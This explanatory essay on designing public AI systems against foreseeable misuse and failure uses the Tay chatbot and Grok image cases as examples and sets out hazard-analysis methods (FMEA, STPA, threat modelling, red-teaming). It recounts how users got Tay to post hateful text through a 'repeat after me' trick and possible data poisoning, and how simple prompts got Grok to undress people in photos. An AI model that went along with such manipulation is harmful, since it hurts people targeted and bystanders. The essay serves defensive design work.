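# Designing AI systems for foreseeable misuse and failure in public-facing deployments

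## What foreseeable misuse and failure mean, and what happened to Tay

A public-facing deployment makes an AI system available to people its developer has not selected or trained. Some will use it in ways the developer did not intend, and it will sometimes fail even when people use it properly. Developers limit the harm by analysing hazards before release, restricting what the system accepts, releasing it in stages, giving different users different access, building it to tolerate faults, and monitoring it so that they can withdraw it. These measures are safeguards, meaning parts of the system or its operation that prevent or reduce harm. Most of them are older than AI. They work less well on a system whose behaviour comes from data, and even less well on one that keeps learning from its users.

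Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016 and withdrew within a day, is a much-discussed example of the problem.

### The Tay case

Fortune (2016) reported on the day of the launch that Microsoft's research arm and its Bing division had built Tay to imitate how 18- to 24-year-olds write on social media. People could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging services GroupMe and Kik. A spokeswoman told CNNMoney (2016) that Tay was only for entertainment, though whatever it learned would inform later products. Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which had about 40 million users. The company explained in its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), that it had wanted to see whether such a bot would be as popular in a very different culture.

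Tay's developers started with anonymised public data and text by professional comedians, according to New America's analysis *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). After the launch, Tay also used people's replies to refine its model of conversation, according to *TayTweets with Trolls*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Microsoft advertised this with the line "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

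Before releasing Tay, Microsoft put in what its apology calls a lot of filtering, ran user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested the bot "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* cites company sources who said there were filters for vulgarity. Tay gave prepared replies on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. But the stated aim of the stress tests was a positive experience, and testing whether a conversation is pleasant mostly shows how a system treats people who want it to work.

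One Twitter user tried to draw an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay, and Tay declined to comment. The user then told it to repeat after him, and it did. According to BuzzFeed News, many of the worst posts followed this pattern. Other users sent Tay pictures of Hitler, exploiting a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. Word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and more people joined in.

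Tay sent over 96,000 tweets in its 16 hours online, by New America's count. That is about 100 a minute, far too many for a team of editors to read before posting. Microsoft deleted some of the tweets and at first played the matter down. "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," the company said in a statement that Fortune (2016) carried the next day, adding that it was making adjustments. Microsoft then took Tay offline.

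Microsoft published its apology on 25 March and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. It said it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and it took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. It qualified this by saying that developers "cannot fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes". The word "coordinated" fits only part of what reporters found. Groups on the message boards encouraged each other, but BuzzFeed News also describes individuals who saw what Tay would say and tried it themselves.

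### Failure, misuse and attack

A failure occurs when a system does not do what it is meant to do, whether or not anyone provoked it. A week later, on 30 March, Tay failed without anyone attacking it. Microsoft had put the bot back online by mistake during a test, and it got stuck in a loop, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second into the feeds of more than 200,000 followers.

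Misuse begins with the user. It can be careless, as when a person plays the caption game with a photograph of a stranger and posts the result without considering how the stranger will react. The user who told Tay to repeat after him misused it deliberately, since he had already seen it refuse. In a coordinated attack, many users share what they know, so once one member of a message board finds a trick, the rest can copy it without having to find it themselves.

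A safeguard that deals with one of these may do little about another. A list of forbidden words will stop many careless users, but it will only slow down a determined one, who can misspell the word or put the same idea politely. It will do even less against a group whose members can share a successful misspelling within minutes. No such list would have caught the loop of 30 March, because its wording was harmless.

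Misuse can also exploit a part of a system that works as designed. If the developers built in "repeat after me", that function did not fail when users misused it. The failure was in the filtering, which should have screened users' sentences before Tay posted them publicly. A designer who looks only for malfunctions will miss hazards of this sort.

### What a designer should have expected

Product-safety engineers were using the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" long before chatbots. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines it as use that the supplier did not intend, "but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour". A note extends this to all types of users, including children, the elderly and people with disabilities.

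EU legislators wrote a similar definition into the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose and may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The reference to other systems is an addition to the older formula and covers misuse that arises when one AI system interacts with another. Intended purpose means the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and advertising, so a company's marketing helps determine what counts as misuse of its product.

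Both definitions refer to how people behave, not to what the designer had in mind. The test is therefore objective and depends on what a competent designer should have expected. ISO/IEC point to "the collective experience of the end user population" as the evidence such a designer would use. They add that the design process should account for known human behaviour, even though it may seem to many suppliers that customers are not using the product as they should. Under this test, a company that never thought of a predictable misuse is no less responsible than one that thought of it and did nothing. Nobody has to answer for behaviour that no competent person could have predicted.

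Microsoft's admission that it had not foreseen the attack therefore does not settle whether it should have. Commentators at the time thought it should have. WGBH's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) said that anything on the internet will attract trolls. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) made the better argument that anyone who has taken suggestions from a live audience knows some people will try to wreck the act, and Microsoft had improvisational comedians on the team. Twitter also had a history of harassment.

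All of these judgements were made in hindsight, and Microsoft had some reason not to expect what happened to Tay. It had released similar bots in China and Japan and, as BuzzFeed News noted, had never seen anything like this. But XiaoIce, the Chinese bot, was a poor guide to American Twitter because it operated where, in New America's words, "free speech is more restricted".

Whether Microsoft could have foreseen the misuse of Tay depends on how narrowly the misuse is described. Perhaps nobody at the company could have predicted the exact trick or when the message boards would take it up. But Microsoft did predict that strangers would try to make Tay say vile things, or it would not have built filters. It could easily have gone on to list the functions that let a user dictate the bot's words, and "repeat after me" would have been near the top of that list. The company's defence is therefore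 weak on the general kind of misuse, though stronger on the speed and scale of what happened.

The law firm White & Case complained in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (May 2025) that several core concepts of the AI Act, including foreseeable misuse, either lack a definition or have one that raises as many questions as it answers. The complaint has some merit, since the Act defines foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour without explaining what makes behaviour foreseeable.

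It is also unclear how much deliberate abuse "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's entry for the term includes a version of the definition with a note that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, describes a separate category in some standards called "abnormal use", which includes sabotage and gross negligence. Its example is a hospital technician who switches off the alarms on a respirator. A manufacturer could argue on that basis that Tay's attackers were saboteurs and that it was not responsible for what they did.

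The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. It covers both systems designed for this purpose and any system where such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has no adequate safeguards against it. In judging the safeguards, the provider must take foreseeable misuse into account, including, according to the preamble, foreseeable attempts to get round them.

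The Act's wider duties, which start later, will require providers of what it calls high-risk systems to assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The same amendment postponed these duties. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists both the old and new dates.

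| High-risk systems | Duties were to apply from | Duties now apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU product-safety law, and safety components of them (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The definition of foreseeable misuse has not changed. Neither list includes entertainment chatbots like Tay, so for most such products foreseeability is more a standard of good design than a legal duty under these provisions.

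### Why public use differs from internal use

A company that gives an AI tool to its own staff knows who the users are. It can train them, set rules and discipline anyone who breaks the rules. ISO/IEC make the same distinction for products in general, noting that training, procedures and protective equipment can control risk in a workplace to an extent that is often impossible in a home or a public place.

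Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 would enjoy breaking a chatbot. There is about a 10% chance that a group of 1,000 employees includes even one such person, while a million members of the public would include about 100. Rare failures also become more frequent with heavier use. If a bot produces one disastrous reply in every 100,000, it would take 200 days to produce one when staff draw 500 replies a day from it, but only about 17 hours at Tay's rate.

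This calculation still makes the public system look safer than it is, because it assumes that users act independently and have the same motives as staff. An employee who makes the office assistant say something racist risks losing their job, while an anonymous stranger who does it on Twitter gains an audience that learns how to do it too.

Misuse can also affect people who never agreed to take part. New America reports that Tay's posts harassed the video game critic Anita Sarkeesian and the game designer Zoe Quinn. A warning on Tay's profile page, or terms that users had to accept, would not have protected either of them. ISO/IEC ask designers to begin a risk assessment by identifying the likely users and also "others affected by the product". For a bot that posts in public, those others could include anyone whose name a user types in or whose photograph a user uploads.

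### Frozen models and continual learning

Tay also differed from an ordinary product because it could change after its release. Seeing why that matters requires a rough idea of how a model works. A model is, in effect, a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, developers give it an example, such as the opening words of a sentence, and have it predict what comes next. A program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the formula produces plausible sentences. No one writes a rule for what it may say about a given subject, so there is no such rule for an inspector to check.

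Most developers then freeze the model before releasing it, meaning that they stop adjusting its parameters. A frozen model can still respond to what a user has just typed, because the input for each reply includes the earlier messages in the conversation, but the conversation does not change the parameters. A user who gets a frozen model to produce something offensive therefore does not change how it responds to the next person.

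Continual learning removes that barrier, because the developer updates the model, or a memory it relies on, with data that arrives during use. Imagine a bot, much simpler than Tay, that answers a certain question by picking at random from 1,000 stored replies. Ten of them are offensive, so a user has a 1% chance of getting one. Then forty people each send the bot 25 offensive replies in an afternoon, and it stores them all. Now 1,010 of its 2,000 replies are offensive, and anyone who asks the question, however innocently, has a slightly more than even chance of getting one. Supplying data to make a learning system behave badly is called data poisoning.

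It is uncertain how much of Tay's offensive output resulted from what it learned from users. Some replies were sentences that users told it to repeat, which requires no learning. But Tay also said, without being told to repeat it, that the Holocaust was made up when someone asked whether it had happened. New America traces replies like this to associations in the original training material and in what users fed it later. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has a record of the case, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, which states more firmly that attackers used the repeat function to skew the data Tay was learning from. Microsoft's apology mentions only "a vulnerability" and does not explain the mechanism. The case is therefore solid evidence of how strangers will treat a public system, but more tentative evidence of how the system changes when it learns from them.

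If Tay did change in this way, the bot that Microsoft withdrew differed somewhat from the one its user studies had covered. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that developers who release learning software take on an extra duty of care.

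## How designers work out what could go wrong

Designers who must answer for predictable misuse can use several engineering methods to predict it. Each method produces a written list of hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm. The National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, put this list at the start of safety work in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Engineers then estimate how likely and how serious each hazard is, choose safeguards, test them, and keep monitoring the system after release.

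The methods differ mainly in where the analyst begins. Suppose a city wants to put a chatbot on its website to tell residents which benefits they can claim.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system and works forward to what happens if one fails. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts it with fault tree analysis, which starts with an unwanted event and works back to its causes.

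*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) divides the procedure into six steps. Analysts list what the system has to do, then the ways each function could fail, then the causes of each failure, and then its effects on the part itself and on the whole system. In the fifth step they score each failure for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. Finally, they propose remedies. For the benefits chatbot, part of the result might look like this:

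| What could go wrong | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives wrong advice about eligibility | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |
| A group makes coordinated attempts to draw out abuse | 5 | 9 | 3 | 135 |
| A user pastes in someone else's personal data | 6 | 5 | 4 | 120 |

Wrong advice is hard to detect because it looks just like correct advice, so it scores 8 for detection. A resident who is wrongly told that she does not qualify will probably go away without complaining. Abuse is easy to detect because the people who provoke it tend to post screenshots. Software can spot some personal data, such as identity numbers, but not a neighbour's illness described in ordinary words.

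The team would address the risk of wrong advice first. It might have staff check a sample of answers every day and then score the row again. If the checks lowered the detection score from 8 to 4, the product would fall to 168. That would still be the highest of the three, so the team would have more to do.

The first row is a failure and the other two are misuse, so an analyst who goes through the components one by one could leave out both of the latter. The occurrence score also works better for mechanical wear than for misuse, because a bearing fails at a fairly steady rate, whereas attempts at abuse can go from rare to constant in an evening once a trick spreads, as they did with Tay.

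### Why multiplying the scores can mislead

The trade magazine Quality Digest (2020) compares two failures that both score 240. The first has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 8 and a detection score of 3. Inspectors will catch most cases of it, but any they miss can kill someone. The second has a severity of 3, an occurrence of 8 and a detection score of 10. Customers will meet it often, but it will annoy them only slightly.

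The scores are ranks, which is a problem when they are multiplied. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but multiplication only makes sense if it is twice as bad, and nobody has shown that it is. According to another Quality Digest article, no one has defined the distance between one rank and the next. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, a paper on the car industry's version of the method, calls it "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

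The steps on a scale can also be very unequal. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies FMEA to radiotherapy, describes its occurrence and detection scales as "highly non-linear" but keeps the multiplication for consistency and convenience. Suppose that each step up the chatbot's occurrence scale triples the number of cases, and each step up the detection scale triples the share of cases that go undetected. Abuse would then happen 81 times as often as the pasting of personal data, and each case would be a third as likely to go undetected, so there would be 27 times as many undetected cases of abuse. Yet the products, 135 for abuse and 120 for pasting personal data, make the two problems look almost equal.

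Small disagreements between assessors can also change the ranking. If one assessor gave the personal data row a 5 for detection instead of a 4, its product would rise to 150 and it would rank above abuse. Wrong advice is more secure in first place because, on the threefold scales, it would still produce nine times as many undetected cases as abuse, and its severity is higher.

Car manufacturers have moved away from the multiplied score. AIAG (2019), an American industry body, replaced it with "Action Priority" tables in a handbook written with its German counterpart. According to Quality Digest, the tables give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Even under the old approach, a severity of 9 or 10 called for attention however low the multiplied score was. If a city rated the severity of wrong advice as 9 because a family could lose its home, it would have to address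 the problem under either system.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), her central idea was that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component. The analyst therefore starts with the losses people want to avoid, then studies who or what controls the system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out four steps, which the city could apply as follows.

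1. **Name the losses and hazards.** One loss would be that a resident goes without money she is entitled to. A hazard that leads to it is a chatbot that states rules no longer in force. Turned round, the hazard becomes a constraint: the chatbot must not state out-of-date rules.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The benefits office sends new rules to the web team, the web team loads them, and the chatbot advises residents. Complaints travel back the other way.
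3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and considers four possibilities: nobody gives it, someone gives it and it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or not long enough. Suppose the web team can suspend answers about a particular benefit. It might not do so when the rules change. It might suspend a topic that was working well, or act a week late, or lift the suspension before loading the new text.
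4. **Write loss scenarios.** These explain how the unsafe action could come about. Perhaps the benefits office emails the new income limit on a Friday, and the only person who loads the rules is on leave.

In that scenario the chatbot accurately reports the text it has and the email arrives, but residents still get wrong advice. An FMEA of the chatbot alone could easily miss this problem. STPA produces a set of constraints and requirements, each of which the analyst can trace back to a loss.

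According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Leveson and her co-author John Thomas hold that STPA takes less time than older methods and finds more causes, though they are hardly neutral because they wrote its handbook. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. Finding them at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for a small effort, but it is one company's estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

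Mylius also found that the leading AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to find hazards, but described no systematic method. Language models can now do some of the work of STPA, which may make it more attractive to these companies. Using language models this way also creates new hazards, which *Who Analyses the Analyser?* examines by applying STPA to such a tool. Someone could tamper with the description of the system and so steer the analysis, or the tool could attribute results to the wrong version of the model.

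### Users, attackers and past incidents

FMEA and STPA help analysts organise possible failures, but the analysts still have to think of them. For careless misuse, they can draw on psychology. In *Design to fail?*, Schaub and Badke-Schaub (2024) sort human errors by source. People forget things, misjudge risks, lose concentration, misread instructions and decide in haste. Schaub and Badke-Schaub note that under the EU's Machinery Directive, manufacturers are expected to allow for errors caused by distraction, fatigue, routine or poor understanding, such as pressing the wrong button.

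They also describe the "Dirty Dozen", twelve conditions that make errors more likely in aviation and similar work, including fatigue, stress, distraction and pressure. A resident who uses the chatbot on her phone at midnight, with a claim due the next day, is subject to all four. She will skim the answer and may read "you may qualify if your income is below the limit" as "you qualify". Schaub and Badke-Schaub recommend, among other remedies, feedback that lets users notice their own mistakes. For example, the chatbot could repeat the facts it based its answer on and ask her to confirm them.

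*Design to fail?* is a concept paper with no new data, and it gives no rates for these errors. It can help a team list failure modes for an FMEA, but not estimate how often each one occurs. Parts of the Dirty Dozen, such as lack of teamwork, also fit an aircraft maintenance crew better than a person alone with a phone.

For deliberate misuse, designers write misuse cases. A misuse case is a use case for someone who means harm, describing what that person wants and the steps by which the system would provide it. For example, a man wants to know whether his former partner has claimed housing support. He gives the chatbot her name and date of birth, says he is her, and asks how the claim is going. The designers follow the steps until the harm occurs, then look for the earliest step at which a safeguard could stop him.

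Threat modelling, which comes from computer security, is more systematic. Analysts list what is worth protecting, who might want to attack it, and every point where an outsider can put something into the system. They then work through the possible attacks at each point. The city's chatbot might have three entry points: typed messages, uploaded documents and any web pages it reads. Analysts can start from published catalogues of threats. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for organisations deploying AI agents, points to those from MITRE ATLAS and OWASP, a software security group.

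Cuneo and colleagues advise treating a chain of events as a single scenario. An attacker might hijack an AI agent's goal, exploit a faulty permission, expose private data and cause a financial loss. If separate departments each take one link, nobody sees the whole chain. Zunger, a senior security officer for AI at Microsoft, describes the same danger in *How to deploy AI safely*. In his example, the security team decides something is a privacy problem, the privacy team decides it is a security problem, and neither deals with it. Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test whether their method improves decisions.

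Designers can also search past incidents. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm, and searching it by type of harm will usually turn up more than searching for similar products. Records that predate a technology can also help. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) used the categories in the US register of fatal crashes to look for hazards in an automated driving system. When lane markings are missing, such a system may follow the car ahead. The register includes many drivers who swerved, which led the researchers to realise that the system could follow a swerving car. But incident collections contain only what someone reported, and they rarely include near misses. They also don't count how often people used a product without trouble, so they cannot show how likely an incident is.

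### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with harm from systems that have no faults but are not good enough for the situation. ISO (2022) gives the example of a car that brakes automatically because its fault-free sensors and software have mistaken a road sign for a vehicle. The standard defines "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk of this kind, and its introduction singles out systems that use machine learning.

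The standard divides situations according to whether the designers know about them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The system already copes | Designers improve the system or restrict its use |
| **Unknown** | Designers need not look for these | Designers search for these |

When designers discover an unknown hazard, it becomes a known one. Once they have dealt with it and shown that the remedy works, it becomes a known harmless situation. Suppose residents start pasting threatening letters into the city's chatbot and asking whether they really owe the money. Nobody planned for this, and the chatbot guesses. Once a trial reveals the problem, the team can have the chatbot refer such letters to a debt adviser and, if tests show that this works, count the situation as known and harmless.

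Specialists told Becker and colleagues that they reduce unknown hazards by combining structured analysis, including FMEA and STPA, with road tests and simulation. A road test may reveal a new kind of situation by chance, and engineers can then simulate many variations of it. The specialists agreed that they were unlikely ever to find all the unknown hazards. The aim, as ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes it, is therefore evidence that a vehicle is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown and unsafe situations. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the manufacturer must also check in the field whether its risk estimate at release was accurate.

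Becker and colleagues analysed one generic motorway system and identified 59 possible triggers of hazardous behaviour in the limits of its sensors, algorithms and other parts, and 22 more in foreseeable misuse. They ran no simulations or tests, so the study does not show how many triggers they missed.

The National Academies describe many uses of machine learning as "open worlds", in which a system keeps meeting new objects, vehicles or diseases even inside its operating domain (the conditions its designers built and tested it for). A chatbot's world is very open because it accepts any sentence. A system could be designed to recognise what is new and respond cautiously, but this never works perfectly, because a model learns to represent the differences that mattered in its training data and can fail to detect something that is new in another respect.

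The standard needs some adapting for chatbots, because it leaves out cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. ISO uses "misuse" to mean such things as switching on a motorway function in a city, which can directly trigger dangerous behaviour, or falling asleep while supervising the car, which leaves nobody to correct it. It adds that overconfidence in a system can lead to misuse. This would cover a resident who trusts the benefits chatbot too much, but not a group that sets out to make it abusive. The city would need threat modelling to prepare for such a group.

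### What red-teaming finds and misses

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system cause harm before others do. They start with a working system and some idea of which harms matter, and they produce examples of bad behaviour that the developers can reproduce and fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says red-teaming has an advantage over fixed sets of test questions because testers can adapt to the system they are testing. It also warns that a risk isn't necessarily low just because a red team didn't find it. Results depend on who the testers are, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make, and which tools the system can use.

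Much of the recent criticism concerns the choice of testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) summarizes the case against relying on a company's own staff: they are not independent enough of the product, they prefer the developer's categories of harm to those that users would name, and they are too alike. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that repeating tests does not necessarily widen coverage if the company keeps assembling its teams in the same way. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), testers also concentrate on the model and neglect the application around it and its social setting. Such a team might work on getting the city's chatbot to swear and never notice that it misleads residents who write poor English.

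Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how well a clean test result distinguishes a safer system from a less safe one. Suppose a system produces harmful output either once in 1,000 prompts or half as often, and testers try 520 prompts without seeing any harm. The chance of that is about 59% for the worse system and 77% for the better one, so the result barely helps to tell them apart. It helps much more with common harms. If the rates are one in 100 and one in 200, a clean result is nearly 14 times as likely from the better system. Kaur compared eight sets of test prompts with this standard and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

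Skilled attackers can make up for a small number of test prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. A single failure of that campaign would be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the one-in-1,000 example. If the campaign would also succeed against 90% of safe systems, its failure would be no evidence of safety. The percentage of attacks that succeed, which developers often publish, is therefore a poor guide by itself. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) raises similar doubts about using these percentages to compare systems. Kaur's calculations also assume that the prompts are roughly independent and that the model does not behave differently when it detects a test.

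Testers who know which failures matter most can make much better use of a small number of trials. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, used 824 recorded trials of an airline service agent, built on the older model GPT-4o, in 70 scenarios. They weighted each scenario by the consequences of failure, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action. With 50 trials, a method that used these weights and learned from each result found 86% of the weighted failures that a perfect choice of trials would have found, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly. A much simpler rule, which multiplied the weight by the failure rate so far, found 82%.

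This is a good reason to do a hazard analysis before testing, since the analysis can provide the weights. But the gain shrank as the budget grew, and because all 70 scenarios were written before the experiment began, the method could not find failures in any other situation.

### Yampolskiy's rule

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave a rule for predicting failures in Harvard Business Review's *What Will Happen When Your Company's Algorithms Go Wrong?* (2017): "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He based the rule on a list of incidents from 2015 and 2016, and used it to predict that AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients and that joke-writing software would sometimes not be funny. He advised companies to work out what could go wrong, what the product should do, what would happen if it did not, and whether they had a plan to limit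 the damage.

The advice is sound, but the rule predicts very little, because any system with some chance of failing at each use will almost certainly fail if people use it long enough. A spam filter that loses one important email in 100 fits the rule as well as one that loses one in ten million. The rule does not show when or how often a system will fail, or how bad the failures will be. An FMEA has columns for these. Yampolskiy's list has the same weakness. It includes a game of Go that DeepMind's AlphaGo lost in 2016 to Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in a match that AlphaGo won by four games to one.

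*Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018) makes the testable prediction that AI failures will become steadily more frequent and more serious. But a rise in incidents would not show that systems were getting less reliable, because people use far more of them every year.

### The Grok images

The rule also applies only to systems that fail to do what their designers intended. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, caused serious harm by doing what its users asked. In December 2025 and January 2026, people used it on the social network X to undress women and children in photographs. Requests as simple as "remove her clothes" were enough, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, analysed more than 20,000 images made with Grok and found that over half showed people in "minimal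 attire". Most of these people were women, and 2% appeared to be minors.

Anyone writing misuse cases for a tool that edits photographs of real people could have foreseen this from earlier examples. In 2019, an app called DeepNude digitally undressed women in photographs, until its developer withdrew it amid public outrage. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that did the same.

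The restrictions came in stages, and by 9 January only paying subscribers could generate images on X. TechSpot pointed out that users who did not pay could still make images in the separate Grok app. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, reports that critics called the restriction insulting and ineffective. Nolan also reports that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations.

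On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. The Washington Times (2026) noted a day later that, according to several reports, the editing restriction was not yet working.

The early restrictions left obvious gaps. Limiting access to subscribers assumed that people would behave better once the company had their card details, and the limit did not cover the app. The geographical block depended on local law, although the harm to the person in the picture is the same everywhere. A threat model made before the release would have listed the app, the website, and the editing and generating functions together. It is not publicly known whether xAI made one. If it did, the problem was the decision to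 release anyway, and a better method of finding hazards would not have helped.

The EU's ban on AI nudification systems took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers foreseeable output, so providers now have a legal reason to look for this kind of misuse before release. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as possible safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who steered the amendment.

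### The hindsight objection

A company in xAI's position could reply that everything looks foreseeable afterwards, and there is good evidence for the general point. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who had been told the outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Investigators who have seen the harm may likewise overestimate how clearly a designer could have foreseen it.

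The best way to judge what a team could have foreseen is to rely on evidence from before the event. Zunger recommends a written safety plan that the team starts on the day someone has the idea for a project and updates as the project changes. It should list what might go wrong and how to respond to each problem, and include a plan for surprises. He also wants test cases for confused users and for attackers. Dated documents like these show what the team had thought of, and earlier incidents show what anyone could have found by searching, so investigators don't have to depend on memory or imagination.

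Written analyses are imperfect evidence of what was foreseeable. A company that fears lawsuits may avoid writing its worries down, so an omission does not prove that a hazard was unforeseeable. Another may list hundreds of hazards to protect itself, in which case almost anything that happens will be on the list. An investigator should also look at how the company ranked the hazard and responded to it.

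The objection is weaker when similar incidents have happened before. It has some force for Tay, since Microsoft's earlier bots had run without such trouble, but almost none for Grok, because people had been using software to digitally undress people in photographs for more than six years.

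## Restricting what a system accepts and what it is used for

Once a team has listed the hazards, it can remove some by making the system do less. For example, a chatbot that does not accept photographs cannot add cruel captions to them. The inputs and uses that remain make up the operating domain, which the designers have built and tested the system for. The table lists four ways to narrow the domain for the city's benefits chatbot, from strictest to loosest.

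| Restriction | What passes | What it stops | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed choices in place of free text | The options on the menu | All other input, including abuse and pasted letters | A resident picks the wrong option, or the prepared answer is out of date |
| A limited task with approved sources and tools | Any question, which the chatbot answers from the city's own pages | Any action for which the chatbot has no tool | The model misreads a page, or fills a gap with something from its training |
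| A classifier that screens requests or answers | Text that the classifier scores as acceptable | Text that resembles the harmful examples in its training data | Harmful text that looks harmless, and advice that is polite but false |
| Written instructions to the model | Any text | Nothing for certain, though the model usually follows the instructions | Users talk the model out of following them |

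Of the four, only fixed choices let staff check every answer in advance. A menu with six benefits, five types of household and four income bands has 120 combinations, and staff can read the answers to all of them before the release. However, a resident whose situation is not on the menu gets no help.

In the second row, the limit on tools is much firmer than the limit on sources. If the chatbot has no function for changing a claim, no prompt can make it change one, because ordinary software outside the model controls what it can do. With approved sources, a program searches the city's pages for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer, but nothing ensures that the answer agrees with the passages.

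Developers often use several of these restrictions at once. They can also restrict the data a system learns from, which matters mainly for systems that keep learning after release.

### The operating domain of a robotaxi

Companies that run driverless taxis in California must tell the authorities their operating domain, meaning the places and conditions in which their cars are designed to drive themselves. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved for the company in November 2025. The domain covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways inside a mapped area, at all hours and speed limits and in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road.

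Waymo can also tighten these limits for some or all of its cars at short notice. It suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and local flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Five days later it paused the service again before a stormy Thanksgiving week (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). If a car meets conditions outside its limits, Waymo has designed it to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe.

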